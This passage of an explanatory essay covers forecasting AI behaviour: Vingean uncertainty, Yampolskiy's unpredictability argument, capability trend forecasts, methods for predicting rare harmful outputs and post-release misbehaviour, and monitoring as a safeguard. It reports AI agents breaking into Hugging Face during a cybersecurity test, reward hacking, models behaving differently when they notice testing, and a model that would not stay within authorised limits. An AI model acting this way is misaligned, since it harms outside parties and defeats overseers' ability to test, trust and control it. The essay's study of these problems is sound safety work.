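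The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes further, arguing in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". List dislikes the phrase because it may suggest a lesser kind of free will. Martela's two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says we need to assume the latest agents have free will if we want to understand them and predict their behaviour.

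Assuming that an agent has goals often helps predict what it will do, as it does with a chess computer. But a developer can also predict an AI system without assuming that it has goals or makes choices. The developer can copy the system, which nobody can do with a person, then give the copy the same input and watch what it does.

### Playing against something better than you

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To know what such a character would do next, Vinge would have had to be as intelligent as the character.

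If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers weren't nearly that good at chess, so they couldn't have predicted its moves in their heads, but they still knew it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses this term for being less sure of an agent's actions, and more sure of their result, because the agent is smarter than you.

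Arbital applies Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov to a machine, Deep Blue, and adds a comparison. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every move it could make. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts for the two programs are identical in any given position, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

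Suppose Deep Blue and RandomBlue each make a move to which you gave a 2% chance, such as giving up a queen. If Deep Blue does this, the move probably works for a reason you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, but if RandomBlue does it, an unlikely random number came up, and you should expect to win sooner. So a surprising action can raise or lower your estimate of an agent's chances, depending on how competent you think the agent is. People watching an AI agent at work have this problem whenever it does something odd.

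The uncertainty disappears in games simple enough for people to solve. Nobody can play noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, because ordinary people already know the best moves. It also disappears if you have your own copy of Deep Blue and enough time to run it, but you could then use your copy to play as well as Deep Blue does, so the argument still holds.

### Does unpredictability rule out safe AI?

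The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it rules out completely safe AI. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and argues as follows:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
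4. But by definition, nobody is.

He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

The proof may well show that nobody could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions unaided. But people could still predict many of them, and safety doesn't require predicting them all. Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable, but they could do no harm beyond losing a game of chess. Yampolskiy concedes that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between, just as we can predict ordinary physical processes without tracking each atom. He thinks we can still aim for safer AI.

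He also cites Rice's theorem, under which no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a certain way. Like Turing's result about the halting problem, this limit applies only to methods meant to work on all programs, so engineers can still prove that a particular program never does a particular thing.

His more worrying argument is that there are countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most of them have bad side effects. Predicting that an agent will reach its goal therefore doesn't tell you what damage it will do on the way. You may be sure that your friend will get you to the airport, for example, without knowing whether he will drive on the pavement.

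Someone who wants a safe AI agent must be able to predict that it won't take certain steps, without predicting which steps it will take. Nobody can be 100% certain of this, just as nobody can be 100% certain that a bridge will stay up. How close to certainty people can get depends on the system. Since 2019, researchers have begun to make forecasts about real systems and check them.

### Forecasting ability

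The capability of the best systems has been the easiest thing to forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

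The growth looks regular, but a forecast depends heavily on which years one extrapolates from. In the same table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In one year, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 3.6 and the faster one by about 17. Estimates that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published in May and June 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight. (The institute's figure is for tasks that a system completes 80% of the time.)

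METR then ran short of hard tasks. In May 2026, it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Even a correct forecast of the next doubling could therefore be impossible to confirm.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score would be about 166 in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 167.

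That is an impressive match for such a crude method. But Epoch also found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. And we could forecast a system's ability perfectly and still not know what it will do with that ability, as the geologist found with the woman and her crowbar.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

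A developer might test a model on a million prompts, while its users send billions. If one prompt in a hundred million makes the model do something it should refuse, the test would probably contain no such prompts, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast some of these failures before any occur. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal 9,999 times might get a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test prompt. They then look at how quickly it rises among the riskiest prompts and assume that the pattern continues:

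$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = c + d \log n$$

Here only one prompt in $n$ has a probability of $Q(n)$ or higher of producing a harmful answer, and $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts. An invented example with 1,000 test prompts illustrates this.

| Riskiest prompt in every | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
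| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The number of zeros falls by a third between the first two rows, from six to four. The forecast assumes that it falls by a third again with each further row. The model would look safe in the test, where even the worst prompt almost never works. But among 100,000 prompts, somebody would probably find one that works about once in 60 tries.

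The researchers tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across a larger set of tests, the forecasts of the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

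The method can fail badly if a small test misses a rare, unusually risky kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on real users' prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast how likely the worst of them were to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster can do well by looking only at the common prompts. They therefore change the model during training. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. They keep the adjustment for a given prompt only if it would lower the risk on that prompt, because a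 model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

The training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. Worst-case risk also fell at least about as much as it did under training that aimed only to reduce risk. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changed the model as little as possible typically cut the forecast error by a factor of about three.

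Schwarzer and Niekum steer the system they are forecasting, much as a video platform might steer its audience. Retraining a person to make their worst behavior easier to predict would be sinister, but doing so with a machine seems reasonable.

### Replaying old conversations

Developers also want to know how common more ordinary kinds of misbehaviour will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models. The researchers take recent conversations between users and the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply, and another AI system checks it for misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the forecast for the new model after release.

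The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at what had happened. Their method is close to a real version of the machine Aaronson imagined predicting Alice, except that it gives rates for a population of conversations.

When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in ordinary use of the new model, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI also tested with prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time, while testing with those prompts was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

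However, the new method did only about as well on average as a stronger baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The method beat this baseline for 11 of the 20 types of misbehavior. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning on 8 of those 11 types. As with people's movements, a forecast of no change is hard to beat when behavior stays the same.

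The largest forecasting error was for a kind of "reward hacking", which means finding a shortcut that earns a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. For example, a tool might not respond as it had in the original conversation. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so the model and the conversations matched, but the rates still differed from those in real use. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

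Long-running agents are probably harder to forecast than chatbots, because an agent that works for hours changes its surroundings at every step. These forecasts covered single replies in ChatGPT, but the researchers also tried simulating the tools that agents use inside OpenAI and report promising results.

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the test a poor forecast, much as Bob the rebel spoils any forecast he sees. Replaying real conversations also helps avoid this problem, because models suspected a test in the replays about as rarely as in real use.

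### Are the mistakes random or systematic?

Suppose you ask two AI systems the same question 100 times, and both usually get it wrong. One always gives the same wrong answer, and the other gives a different answer almost every time. The first is easier to predict, but it might also be more worrying, because its mistakes are all in the same direction.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between these two kinds of error with a standard formula from statistics:

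$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it measures the share of the error that is random, not the amount. If a model's total error falls from 10 to 5 while its variance falls from 4 to 3, both bias and variance shrink, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

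The researchers generally gave each model at least 30 attempts at each task, and the tasks included science questions and programming problems. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more random their errors became. This could be partly because harder questions take longer. But longer attempts at the same question also had more random errors than shorter ones, even though both were right about equally often.

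As models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. So making a model bigger won't necessarily make its failures more consistent.

Averaging ten independent answers to a question reduces the variance to about a tenth of a single answer's but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging doesn't help once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, because the action has already taken effect.

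Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be right for the tasks they studied, which had clear correct answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what developers wanted and what training rewarded. They acknowledge that if the training goal is wrong, systematic error could come to dominate as models become more capable. An agent that has learned to seek a good score could then pursue it very persistently.

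### A known goal and an unexpected route

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The Decoder had given stealing the answers as the motive when it described OpenAI's earlier account.

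It would have been easy to predict that agents taking a test would try to pass it, but that prediction wouldn't have led anyone to expect them to break into another company. Yampolskiy's warning about routes applies here. When a friend drives you to the airport, you can forecast well from their goal partly because you know roughly what they won't do to get you there. With an AI agent, people often have to learn what it won't do by watching it.

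OpenAI describes a milder example in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. During limited internal use, a model designed for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole run. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need to watch models closely and be able to stop them. This kind of feedback doesn't require a forecast of every failure, just as a thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast. But it does require noticing a problem in time to correct it, and some of an agent's actions can't be undone.

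### Forecasting progress that people can stop

Forecasters also have to predict developers' decisions, such as OpenAI's pause, because AI progress depends on them.

For example, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Someone who had predicted the release date from OpenAI's earlier releases would have been wrong, even if they had predicted the model's capabilities exactly. The same month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

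Shelving a finished model and pausing training affect different forecasts. Shelving delays public use and testing of a model the company already has, while pausing training delays the ability itself. A graph of public test scores might look equally flat in both cases.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of ability, makes its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore cover technical questions, such as how quickly systems improve and how much they can speed up further research, but leave out the chance that companies, governments or the public will decide to slow progress.

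Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 if everyone goes as fast as possible, and a 20% chance if there is a serious slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 50%, the overall forecast is

$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$$

A reader who took the 60% as an ordinary forecast would overestimate the chance by 20 points. But if the forecasters have judged the technical questions correctly, the 60% is still useful as an upper limit, because progress can't go faster than is technically feasible.

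Like a pollster, a forecaster giving the overall chance also has to allow for the effect of publishing it. The forecast may alarm people into slowing down or excite investors into funding faster progress.

If developers slow down, nobody will be able to check the forecast that assumed full speed, just as nobody can check Fisk's forecast for the Mississippi. While developers are still going at full speed, forecasters can check shorter-term predictions, such as how quickly the length of task that AI can handle will double, but somebody will have to write longer tasks to measure this.
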